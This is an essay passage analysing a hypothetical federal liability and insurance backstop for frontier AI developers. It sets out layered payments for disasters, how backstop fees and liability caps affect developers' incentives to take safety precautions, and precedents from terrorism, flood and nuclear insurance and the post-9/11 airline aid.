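Suppose Congress set up a scheme for five frontier developers. Each must buy a $2 billion policy and pay the next $18 billion of any loss it causes. All five, including the one at fault, then share the next $50 billion equally. The federal government covers the following $430 billion, and the law frees the developers from any further liability. The table shows who would pay, in billions of dollars:

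| Who pays | $5 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer at fault, before the pool | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Pool of five developers | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Federal government | 0 | 0 | 430 |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |

The scheme works well for the first two losses, compensating victims in full at no expense to taxpayers. The largest loss, $5 trillion, is about as much as the federal government collects in a year, and victims would bear nine-tenths of it. Including its share of the pool, the developer at fault pays $24 billion for the $50 billion disaster and $28 billion for the one a hundred times larger.

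The pool might also fail when victims needed it. Utilities keep selling electricity after another company's reactor melts down, but a major AI disaster could drive away every developer's customers and investors at once. If two of the five members could not pay, the pool would lose $20 billion of its $50 billion.

### Charging for the backstop

Whether the scheme makes developers careful depends largely on what they pay for the federal layer. Take a developer worth $1.5 trillion that has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance and prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. Leaving out any change in its insurance premium, and assuming that victims could prove their claims, the developer would save:

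| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| No backstop and no cap | $1.5 billion |
| Free backstop, with the cap | $28 million |
| Backstop with the same fee for every developer | $28 million |
| Fee equal to the developer's expected cost to the government | $458 million |
| Fee equal to all expected harm above the pool | About $5 billion |

With a free backstop, the developer wouldn't buy the precaution it would have bought without one. A fee based on its own risk restores the incentive, and a fee covering all the harm makes it stronger than liability alone could. Without a backstop, however, a start-up worth $3 billion would save only $3 million by taking the precaution, so a cap would remove very little of its incentive and a fee would have far more effect.

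The argument for a free backstop is that it is simple and can start quickly, because Congress needn't estimate the risk before insurers begin selling policies. Charging nothing also avoids setting a fee so high that it stops useful work. Society gains from AI too, which may justify having the public share some of the risk. These reasons are strongest where a market has collapsed, as terrorism insurance had in 2002, and weaker for frontier AI. Nuclear suppliers told Congress they wouldn't take part without a limit on their liability, but Anthropic has raised more than $200 billion with no such limit.

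Tran warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and that governments might compete to offer developers the easiest terms. He finds that few scholars want the state to bear the whole cost unless it is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. That exception might cover a military model but would not cover a consumer chatbot.

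Charging for a backstop is difficult mainly because experts disagree enormously about the risk, and the fee would vary in proportion to their estimates. Weil's juries would face the same problem. Politicians also tend to keep such fees down. The federal flood insurance program charged many homeowners too little for decades, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt.

Even a badly set fee could do some good if developers paid less when they took precautions that most experts considered worthwhile, as with an insurer's discounts. Trout and colleagues suggest that federal officials begin by commissioning models of AI catastrophes through the terrorism program, which would give them at least some basis for setting a price.

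Penalties can also preserve some incentive to be careful. The Department of Energy covers all the liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. But it can fine them for breaking safety rules even if nobody is hurt, and managers who knowingly break the rules can face criminal charges. Officials can impose these fines without estimating the chance of a disaster, but they have to know which safety rules are worth enforcing.

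### Bailouts without a scheme

Developers might not bear the whole loss even if governments refused to create a backstop. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress aided the airlines, although they had paid no fee for the help. It gave them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover, and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion.

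A large AI developer could expect similar treatment. Its failure would hurt the cloud companies it owes money to, businesses that depend on its models and perhaps the armed forces. If the $1.5 trillion developer thought there was an even chance that Congress would fully protect its owners, the precaution would be worth $750 million a year to it instead of $1.5 billion. That is still enough to justify spending $50 million, but it might not justify delaying a profitable release.

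The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* cites the likelihood of hasty government aid as a reason to renew the terrorism program. The group represents property owners who benefit from the program, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for AI too. Before a disaster, Congress can require fees, inspections and incident reports in return for promising a backstop. Afterward, it would be negotiating while victims waited for money and the company threatened to close.

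Congress could also protect victims without protecting shareholders. The government could pay claims promptly, take over the victims' right to sue, and pursue the developer for everything it owned. A developer worth $1.5 trillion would then have as much to lose as it would without a backstop. Developers would much prefer a cap on their liability, and insurers might still want to limit their own exposure, which they could do in their policies.
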